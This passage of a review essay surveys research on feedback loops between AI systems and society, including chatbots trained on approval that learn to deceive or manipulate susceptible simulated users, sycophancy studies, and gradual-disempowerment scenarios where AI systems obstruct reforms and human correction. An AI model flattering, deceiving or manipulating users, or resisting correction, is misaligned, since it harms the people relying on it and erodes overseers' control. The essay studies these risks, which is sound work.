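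So small a minority is enough because a chatbot can treat susceptible users differently. Suppose encouraging a harmful habit gains 1 point from a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else. A chatbot that had to treat everyone alike would gain from encouragement only if more than half its users were susceptible, but one that can tell users apart can encourage only the susceptible ones and gain however few there are. Paid raters usually reveal nothing about themselves to the model, so it can't target them individually, but a user seeking advice reveals a great deal.

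The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Making safety examples as much as 75% of the training data reduced harmful behaviour only a little, even though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Those tests mostly failed to detect the problem, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from before training. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips, for instance by bringing up the weather.

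Shorter horizons, one remedy for systems that learn to change people, would not have helped here because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and manipulation earned reward immediately. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

The experiment used no real users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems and made the simulated users susceptible by design. It therefore shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many there are. In support, Williams and colleagues cite a study with human evaluators, also from 2024, in which Wen and colleagues found that approval training could teach models to mislead people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

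### Winning customers, voters and followers

Approval can also come from an audience choosing between rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Audiences of 20 simulated people picked the better of two messages. El and Zou trained each model on the winning messages and, in a second version, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Another model then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for the second version.

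| Share of messages containing | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

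Nine of the ten rates rose, and the trained models won 50.5% to 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. One sales pitch for a watch included a made-up silicone case. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, but the news article had said at least 78.

The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look steeper than this. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is for Qwen, where it went from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training. For sales, the paper pairs a 6.3-point gain with a 14% rise in misrepresentation, but the 14% comes from a different version of the training. The version that produced the gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

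It is also unclear whether the false claims helped the models win. Qwen's sales pitches contained 40% more misrepresentation after training but won hardly any more contests. Some of the increase may have been a side effect of training a model on its own writing. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help to show how much.

The gain in persuasion carries over to people, at least for sales. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

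The simulated audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't penalise invented facts. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, accuracy was an uncounted attribute. The decline might stop sooner in a real market, because customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, and American law prohibits deceptive selling. Voters have fewer ways to undo their choice. The experiment supports the directional claim for what the models wrote, but it can't show an effect on audiences, because the simulated audience never changed.

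### What flattery does to the person asking

Cheng and colleagues measured how often chatbots flatter people and how the flattery affects users. They gave 11 models questions about everyday problems, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts, which included lying and forging a signature.

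The researchers chose only posts where the forum had not sided with the poster, so the forum's rate of siding with posters was zero and the comparison shows the models at their worst. But judgements from other online workers gave similar results. The models included GPT-4o and others from the same period, and newer ones may behave differently.

The experiments on people had 2,405 American participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed their actions, or one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points, or about 10%, lower.

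The effects were larger, at 21% and 28%, when participants read a single reply about an imaginary conflict. The researchers also asked people to write to the other person in the dispute. Half of those given sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those given critical advice. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI system instead of a human made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect.

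People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality in the live chats, and said they were 13% more likely to return to that chatbot with similar questions. If a company trained on those ratings, it would reinforce the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

Because participants were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that a chatbot's advice can change how people judge a dispute, and therefore strong evidence for the weak claim. The size of flattery's effect is less certain because the experiments had no neutral condition. Part of the gap may come from critical advice making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. The researchers also could not know who had been at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The paper's title mentions dependence, but the experiments measured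 whether people said immediately afterwards that they would use the chatbot again, not their use over months.

Chatbots can also correct people's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot persuaded people by disagreeing with them, which training purely on approval might discourage.

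Longer use may do neither much good nor much harm. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI systems, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither trial found a lasting benefit to well-being, though this is not evidence of harm.

### How users rate the conversations that may harm them

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another version of Claude classified the conversations so that no researcher had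 to read private exchanges.

Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate beliefs about surveillance and persecution. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software. Users often asked what to say to a partner and then appeared to send Claude's wording unchanged.

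Signs of actual harm were rarer. In about 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, such as by sending a message they regretted. These rates could be too low, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. They could also be too high, since a classifier that wrongly flagged just 1 in every 2,000 ordinary conversations would produce a rate of 0.05% from errors alone. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

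A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated bears more directly on approval training. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But users gave well below average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have acted against their own values, probably because the classifier often identified these cases by expressions of regret. Users therefore tended to rate harmful conversations highly unless they had noticed the harm.

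This is a correlation, and people who have long personal conversations may be more likely to give a thumbs-up to any reply. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious one. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not establish. One possibility is that as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people left ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations became a larger part of the sample.

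The researchers also tested whether a preference model shared the users' taste for disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over someone's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best from larger and larger sets. Picking from larger sets optimises harder for the preference model's score, but the share of disempowering answers barely changed. The preference model did not correct the problem, but optimising for users' raw thumbs-up ratings might have made it much worse. Two companies that train on approval could therefore affect their users quite differently, depending on whose approval they collect and what they ask raters to value.

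### Can a whole population lock in a belief?

If chatbots learn from people who have learned from chatbots, errors could circulate between them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with one chatbot and N − 1 users who all estimate the same quantity. Each user keeps gathering evidence. The chatbot combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which users mistake for independent evidence. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the chatbot learns from their inflated confidence.

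Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the chatbot's, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. If every user gains one unit of unfounded confidence, the chatbot absorbs (N − 1)λ₁ units and passes λ₂ times that back to each of them. The echo grows with every round trip if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, one unit comes back as 0.25 and the echo fades. With both weights at 0.2, one unit comes back as 4 and the echo multiplies. New evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so later evidence can never outweigh the echo, and the group stays close to its early beliefs.

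Qiu and colleagues conclude that such a group is certain to settle on a false belief, but they count any estimate that is not exactly right as false. If 100 people each make a first estimate with a typical error of 10, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 1. A group that locked in that average would be overconfident but not far wrong. The danger is greater if people's early errors are all in the same direction.

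The threshold also depends on how λ₁ changes as the number of users grows. If λ₁ stays fixed, any chatbot with millions of users would easily pass the threshold. But if the chatbot averages its users' opinions, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so lock-in requires people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to discount each opinion more heavily as a group gets larger.

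They also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active individuals, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

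The researchers call this early-stage evidence. A new version might be better at certain tasks, so people would ask it about a narrower range of things without changing their beliefs. A company could test the hypothesis more directly by randomly assigning users to models with or without retraining on recent conversations, then surveying the users' beliefs.

### Are people starting to sound alike?

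There is better causal evidence that approval-trained models make writing more uniform. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared essays people wrote alone, with the base model GPT-3, and with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. Essays by different people were more alike when written with InstructGPT, but not with GPT-3. Most of the effect came from the text InstructGPT contributed, and the sentences people wrote themselves were no less varied.

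Chatbots may also be changing how people speak. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) analysed recordings of academic talks and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common after its release. The timing suggests an influence, although some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write. Saying "delve" more often is also a much smaller change than adopting a new opinion.

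An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) bears more directly on opinions. People who wrote with help from a language model that favoured one side of an issue produced text that leaned towards that side. The model's slant caused the shift. The researchers had chosen that slant, so a company could produce the same effect with any objective it liked.

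## Could these feedback loops take the direction of society out of human hands?

People have stepped in to stop some of the loops described so far. OpenAI withdrew a flattering chatbot within days, and the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol. Some AI researchers worry that such interventions will gradually stop working as AI systems take over more decisions and work. Society could then move in a direction that nobody chose or could change, even if no AI system rebelled.

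The argument has two main sources: Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and a longer paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), *Gradual Disempowerment*. Together they give an argument with five premises:

1. People can pursue a goal more easily if they can measure it quickly, and machine learning increases this advantage.
2. Companies and governments that hand decisions and work to AI systems will outcompete those that hold back, so most will do it.
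3. Economies, states and cultures will then depend less on human work and cooperation, so they will have less reason to give people what they want.
4. People will notice some of the harm, but their attempts to correct it will increasingly fail.
5. Eventually the loss of human influence will become permanent.

### Goals that are easy to measure

A political campaign can try hundreds of messages on a voter and keep whichever wins his support. Helping him work out whether the candidate would create the kind of society he wants is much harder to do by trial and error, because nobody can quickly score the result. Christiano similarly notes that it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. Institutions already favour measurable goals, and machine learning strengthens this bias by searching through far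 more strategies than people could.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete proxies gives one reason why unmeasured goals would suffer. In their model, the designer can keep supplying better proxies, but Christiano explains why that might stop working.

Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report 80% of them. The city judges an automated police service by the number of reports. The service could prevent 100 burglaries, which would cut reports from 800 to 720. It could also make the reporting form so tedious that residents report only 60% of burglaries, which would cut reports to 600 and earn a better score. When the city finds out, it adds a survey of how safe residents feel, and the service can then improve its score by hiding news of burglaries.

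Christiano expects people to keep up with such tricks for a while by improving the proxies and banning some kinds of manipulation. In time the job becomes too complex for human reasoning, so the city buys another AI system to do the auditing. The city has to judge the auditor too, and the quick measures are again the easiest to use. By then, large reforms would lower the scores of millions of systems, so training would favour systems that obstruct reform.

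He doubts there would be a clear moment of alarm. People really would get richer for a time, and they could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions roughly in line with what they want. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and most customers have money to spend because they work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People rarely notice this second kind of influence because they have never lived without it.

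States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if most tax revenue comes from the profits of AI systems. Even a dictator currently needs people to staff the police and army, and those people can refuse orders, a check that automated forces would remove.

They make a parallel argument about culture. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems wrote and spread ideas themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data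 of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The example is weak because Sydney at first spread through people who found it entertaining.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to restrain another can simply move the problem. Suppose AI systems replace most workers, and the state taxes the profits and pays everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now rely on the state for their income, and it no longer needs their work or their taxes.

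Badly chosen objectives are only part of this account. Society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system did exactly what its owner specified. A system that keeps a company's books perfectly still replaces an accountant, who can no longer threaten to strike. So even if gradual disempowerment happened, it would not establish the strong claim, because competition and automation would explain much of it.

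### How drift could become permanent

The argument depends most on the premise that correction fails. If people could keep correcting mistakes, the problems described in the rest of the argument would be serious but would not cause a permanent loss.

A simple model shows what failure would require. Let g be the gap between where society is going and where people would take it, from 0 (no gap) to 100 (people have no influence at all). Each year, competition and bad proxies add d points to the gap. People work harder to close a larger gap, but they also have less influence to work with, so each year they remove

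0.2 × g × (1 − g/100) points.

| Gap | Points removed each year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 5.0 |
| 90 | 1.8 |

If d is 2, a gap that starts small settles at about 11. But if a war or an economic crisis suddenly pushed it above about 89, people could no longer remove 2 points a year and would lose their remaining influence. If d is above 5, the gap grows to 100 from any starting point.

Suppose that people could always remove 20% of the gap, however little influence they had left. The gap would settle at 10 if d were 2 and at 30 if d were 6. Drift therefore produces a permanent loss only if people's ability to correct it shrinks as the gap grows.

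One reason to expect this, from Christiano, is that AI systems pursuing proxies would do much of the correcting. Another, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that people would lose the leverage that comes from being needed. Neither work estimates the speed of drift or correction, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the share of popular culture that people create. Wages may give little warning, because in a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

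### Would people correct the measures?

People have often corrected the institutions they built. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare today's AI models with earlier ways of organising information, such as print, markets and bureaucracies. People responded to the harms of those technologies with libel laws, deposit insurance and financial regulators. These remedies worked to varying degrees and required sustained effort and constant revision, so this history gives no reason to expect correction to happen by itself.

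*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) discusses CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and judge officers. Police under-reported crime to improve their figures. One year, recorded crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. People eventually caught the manipulation, but Clarke worries that it would be harder to catch in an AI system whose workings they can't follow.

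In the comments on Clarke's post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputes this. He argues that researchers can inspect an AI system more easily than a human brain, so replacing staff one by one need not make an institution harder to understand. Another commenter replies that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, whereas it is hard to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post. Shah accepts that a single system would probably be harder to understand than the whole institution it replaced, but he expects the chance to prevent failure to come earlier, while AI systems are still replacing individuals.

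In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection, arguing that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down. Jedlička thinks they treat conflict too briefly and assume too readily that the state would win.

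The examples support both sides. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had more leverage because studios needed their scripts, but automation would remove that kind of leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to work while employers still need the people resisting. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier ones, which would help them act in time.

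### Does competition punish bad measures?

Competition might correct bad proxies even if nobody organises against them, so that only reasonably good ones survive. A bank that measures risk badly makes bad loans and loses money to its rivals. A video service that maximises clicks with misleading titles may lose its viewers.

An organisation has a reason to fix a bad measure when the measure hurts the organisation itself, but not when the harm falls on someone else. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Waze, a navigation app that sends drivers down residential streets unsuited to heavy traffic. The drivers save time and keep using the app, while residents can't put pressure on Waze by leaving if they never used it. Some residents reported false road closures to divert the traffic, which worked only because Waze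 relies on reports from the public.

Competition can also keep people using a measure they know is bad. Clarke describes a police chief who realises that a predictive system is unfair but needs it to meet crime targets on a limited budget. Dropping the system would hurt the chief's career if recorded crime then rose. Each police department has a reason to keep using such a system, even though all of them might prefer to stop together.

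Whether competition protects people therefore depends on whom organisations must please to win. At present, these often include human customers, workers and voters. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that organisations will need these people less, competition will protect them less too. Organisations would still lose out by using measures that failed to predict profit or military strength.

### From drift to permanent loss

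*What failure looks like* says little about why people could not eventually recover. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) questions whether its first scenario is likely enough to be worth worrying about, though it does not regard any of its objections as decisive. Clarke tries to fill the gap with five mechanisms:

- **Short-term incentives.** Anyone who holds back alone loses money, votes or influence.
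- **Regulatory capture.** People who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them.
- **Ambiguity.** Measured results look good, while critics can point only to a sense that something is wrong.
- **Dependence.** People lose the skills to do the work themselves, and society cannot function without the systems.
- **Opposition.** The systems obstruct changes that would lower their scores.

Clarke thinks short-term incentives, capture and ambiguity explain delay, while dependence and opposition explain why a delay might become permanent. As an example of dependence, if research showed that using electricity would make the distant future worse, people would probably look for ways to modify the grid before they considered giving up electricity.

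Christiano made a similar point in an interview on the AXRP podcast (2021). He imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

Clarke also looks for precedents. Early farming may have made people less healthy than hunting and gathering, but farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours, and later generations lost the skills to go back. In New Zealand, Māori tribes traded land for British guns and tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered badly in the wars that followed, but together they lost control. In 1769 Māori were the only people in the country, and by 1872 the British had a large say in its future.

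These cases show that groups can lose influence through choices that made sense at the time, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of proxies. The British settlers in New Zealand had their own aims and an army behind them, so that case fits a takeover by a rival group better than a drift caused by poor measurement. Clarke, who calls the precedents far from decisive, chose cases in which people failed to reverse course, and suggests that future work look for cases in which the same mechanisms operated without causing lock-in. Without those cases, nobody can say how often the mechanisms lead to permanent loss.

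Kulveit and colleagues go further than Clarke and claim that disempowerment would be global as well as permanent. Jedlička objects that countries are likely to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, while China's government keeps tighter control over companies and public debate. Countries could then learn from one another's mistakes. The usual reply is that competition would force cautious countries to follow reckless ones, but this assumes that handing over control brings a large and lasting advantage. Handing over control might not bring one if a country's automated institutions increasingly reported success they had not achieved.

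It is also unclear how bad a permanent loss of influence would be. The possibilities Clarke describes range from slow extinction to a world better than today's, in which people live well but have only a small say in the future. An argument that people will lose influence does not establish which outcome would follow.

### Do objectives or owners decide?

The threat model doesn't specify what sets the direction of the drift. One answer is that the objective itself sets it, in ways its owner may neither intend nor notice. In a passage from *Human Compatible* that Clarke quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies this idea to social media. He argues that an algorithm can get more clicks by making users more predictable than by only finding what each user likes. He thinks people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme.

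Suppose a recommender shows ten articles to a reader with varied interests. She clicks on five, because the recommender can't predict what she is in the mood for. A reader devoted to a single cause might click on eight. Turning the first reader into the second would earn three more clicks for every ten articles shown, even if nobody at the company cared about politics.

Predictability alone would not be enough, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the company. The argument works only if extreme users click more often as well as more predictably. Russell acknowledges that there might be articles that committed centrists reliably click on. The argument also requires a training process that rewards changes in users, and tests by Krueger and colleagues showed that not every process does.

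The feed experiments give the argument mixed support. Turning on algorithmic ranking at X moved some users to the right, but turning it off on Facebook and Instagram did not significantly change attitudes. Russell links click-maximising algorithms to the resurgence of fascism and possibly to the end of the European Union, which goes far beyond what the experiments support.

The rival answer is that owners choose objectives and often want, or at least accept, the results. Overdorf and colleagues object to the habit of describing harmful systems as accidents caused by a badly specified objective, because the company may have meant to do what it did. They say Uber matches drivers with passengers to maximise its profit and keep drivers' wages low. An engineer could adjust the system so that drivers of every race earned the same, but this would only spread the low wages evenly.

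In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) makes the same point about advertising. If a social network's algorithm maximises clicks on advertisements and harms teenagers' mental health, it may be doing exactly what the company wants, in which case the conflict is between the company and everyone else. Kasy argues that power lies with whoever controls the "means of prediction", chiefly data and computing infrastructure, because they decide what AI systems maximise.

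Low wages directly raise Uber's profit, so the owner has a reason to want them. The advertising example is different because harm to teenagers does not in itself raise revenue, and a company might gladly avoid it if doing so cost nothing. The owner's priorities explain why the harm to teenagers continues, while the system's objective helps explain why this particular harm arose.

Kasy's argument also gives individual owners less importance than it first seems to. If all private companies maximise profit, replacing one private owner with another should change little, and the important difference is between private and democratic control. But some owners have other aims. Jedlička points out that Elon Musk and his company xAI promoted their chatbot, Grok, as "anti-woke", which suggests that the owner's politics can matter too.

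Public ownership does not remove the problem of narrow measures. Farrell and colleagues argue that before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Central banks do not exist to make a profit, so the profit motive cannot explain that failure. CompStat's users were also public bodies. Neither Overdorf and colleagues nor Kasy compares different owners using the same objective, so their examples show that owners can matter, but not how much.

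### How fast institutions change

Both answers may exaggerate how quickly an AI system can reshape a society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI will be transformative, but expect that its effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly AI capabilities improve. They criticise the belief that superintelligence would remove these limits. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They also want more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

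If they are right, people have more time to notice and correct bad proxies. In the simple model above, slow adoption would mean a smaller d. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, makes this view conditional on there being no sharp break, such as one caused by AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

A slow change can still go in a bad direction. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe is itself gradual, and slow institutions may take as long to correct a harmful system as they took to adopt it. Clarke notes that people might have acted sooner on climate change if its effects had appeared faster. People can also come to depend on a technology that spreads at an ordinary pace. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, counts electricity as a "normal" technology, and Clarke uses electricity as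 an example of something people could hardly give up.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

To find out whether objectives or owners matter more, researchers would need to vary each while keeping the other fixed. Suppose a commercial company and a public broadcaster each run a news feed, first ranked by engagement and then by readers' own ratings. The researchers measure the share of hostile political posts after a year, once writers have had time to adapt. These invented results would favour the objective:

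| Owner | Ranked by engagement | Ranked by readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial company | 30% | 15% |
| Public broadcaster | 28% | 13% |

Changing the objective makes a difference of 15 points, compared with 2 for changing the owner. If the broadcaster's figures were 12% and 10%, and the company's were 30% and 28%, the owner would matter far more than the objective. The owner might act through moderation, hiring or the choice of which writers to pay.

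Owners could still matter even with the results in the table, because they may choose different objectives. If each owner were free to choose, the company might always pick engagement and the broadcaster might always pick ratings. Their feeds would then differ by 17 points, of which 15 would come from the choice of objective, and ownership would explain why they chose differently. Researchers therefore also need to record what owners choose when nobody assigns them an objective.

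Existing studies cover only part of this. Researchers have tested different rankings under the same owner, but only on individual users' feeds, so writers had little reason to adapt. Facebook's 2018 change reached everyone, but it had no comparison group.

Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content both before Musk bought the platform and in 2023, when he owned it, which is the nearest thing to a comparison of owners. This would be evidence that the objective, rather than the owner, was responsible if the company had kept the same objective throughout, but outsiders cannot assume that it did. Future sales of platforms could provide better evidence if companies had to record their ranking weights before and after the sale. Researchers could then compare platforms that kept their formulas under a new owner with platforms that changed their formulas under the same owner.

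## If some influence is unavoidable, what should designers aim for, and who should decide?

Suppose a parole board adopts a score that predicts reoffending accurately and without racial bias. Board members used to argue about whether to release someone. Once the public trusts the score, refusing parole to a high-scoring prisoner may come to seem the only responsible choice, and a member who wants to release him has to explain herself. The score has changed what people consider right, even though its predictions are correct.

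More accurate predictions would not remove this effect, and might strengthen it by giving people more reason to trust the score. If even accurate and well-meant systems change people's standards, designers cannot avoid influencing people by finding a better objective. They have to decide which influence is acceptable, or let somebody else decide.

### Is any objective neutral?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system changes the preferences and values by which people later judge it. For example, people who use AI systems every day may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own. This is one of his reasons for thinking that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, has no fixed target. Another is that people's values conflict, so designers would have to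 choose between them even if nobody's values changed.

Even systems that seem neutral influence people. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often. In the simulated news service, even random recommendations shifted users' interests. Path-specific objectives remove a system's incentive to change someone's beliefs, but designers still have to choose the default course against which they measure change.

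This argument refutes any promise of a system with no influence, but it doesn't follow that all influence is equally bad. A doctor's explanation and a doctor's threat both affect what a patient wants, yet most people can tell informed consent from coercion. Designers can similarly ask how large an influence is and whether people can notice, dispute and reverse it. Großmann himself accepts that alignment research helps to control risks and that designers can specify narrow tasks well enough.

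He also wants designers to judge a system against a target fixed in advance. If they decide what it was supposed to do only after seeing the results, they can call almost any harm "unintended" and almost any success planned.

Gabriel and Keeling proposed in 2025 that AI systems should follow principles chosen by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, but it can still be progress, since people who disagree about taxes often accept the result of the same election.

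### Writing social goals into the objective

A platform can add a social goal directly to its ranking formula:

score = predicted engagement − λ × predicted hostility.

In the earlier example from X, a friend's holiday photo scored 0.235 for engagement and a politician's insult scored 0.57. If a classifier rates the insult's hostility at 0.8 and the photo's at zero, the photo ranks first when λ is above about 0.42. Choosing λ is a value judgement because it sets how much engagement the platform will give up to avoid a given amount of hostility.

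Stanford HAI's *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values* (2024) describes an early test of such a "societal objective function". Researchers rated political posts for eight anti-democratic attitudes, built a feed of 60 posts and showed versions of it to 1,380 people. Those whose feeds moved the most anti-democratic posts down, or replaced them, expressed less animosity towards the other party than those who saw an engagement-ranked feed. The effect was larger among people with weak party loyalties. The language model GPT-4's ratings closely matched the researchers' own, and feeds built from its ratings also reduced animosity, so a platform would not need people to rate every post.

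Participants found the feeds equally engaging, which one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, called exciting news for industry. But they judged only a single short feed, which is weak evidence about revenue because platforms earn money when people keep returning for months. In the longer Prosocial Ranking Challenge, new rankings slightly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. The commercial cost may therefore be small, but a company could not assume it would be zero.

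This approach has the advantage of making a hidden choice of values visible. Ranking a feed only by engagement also assigns a value to hostility, because it promotes insults that people react to. Michelle Lam, another of the researchers, argues that social media already embeds values without stating them.

The difficulty is that somebody has to define the goal. One of the eight attitudes is opposition to bipartisanship. A voter may oppose a compromise because she thinks it would betray people who need help, and a platform that hides her posts for opposing it has taken a side in an ordinary political dispute. Some people might also object to such rules, since adding warnings to posts in the experiment raised concerns about free speech among conservatives. A platform could be less paternalistic by penalising only support for violence, on which there is more agreement, but it would then affect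 fewer posts.

### Rewarding agreement across political divides

Bridging avoids some of this difficulty by rewarding content that both sides support, so the platform does not have to say which opinions are good. The best-known example is Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, which lets users of X write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note only if people with different points of view support it. Meta has adopted a similar system, according to *Community Notes* (2025).

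As Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, explain, the algorithm tries to separate a note's quality from its ideology. *Community Notes by X* describes how it codes each rating as 0 (not helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 1 (helpful), and models it as a sum of four terms:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The algorithm infers the viewpoints of the rater and the note, fᵤ and fₙ, from who tends to agree with whom. Their product is positive when a note suits the rater's side and negative when it does not. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

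Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. The baseline is 0.3, and all the raters are equally generous, so iᵤ is zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful by the larger camp | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Rated helpful by the smaller camp | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's appeal, iₙ | 0.2 | 0.45 |

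Note A has the higher average because the larger camp rates it highly. In the model, its ratings are 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from that camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from the other. If the threshold for iₙ were 0.4, the platform would show only Note B. The real calculation is harder because most people rate only a few notes and the algorithm has to estimate every term at once.

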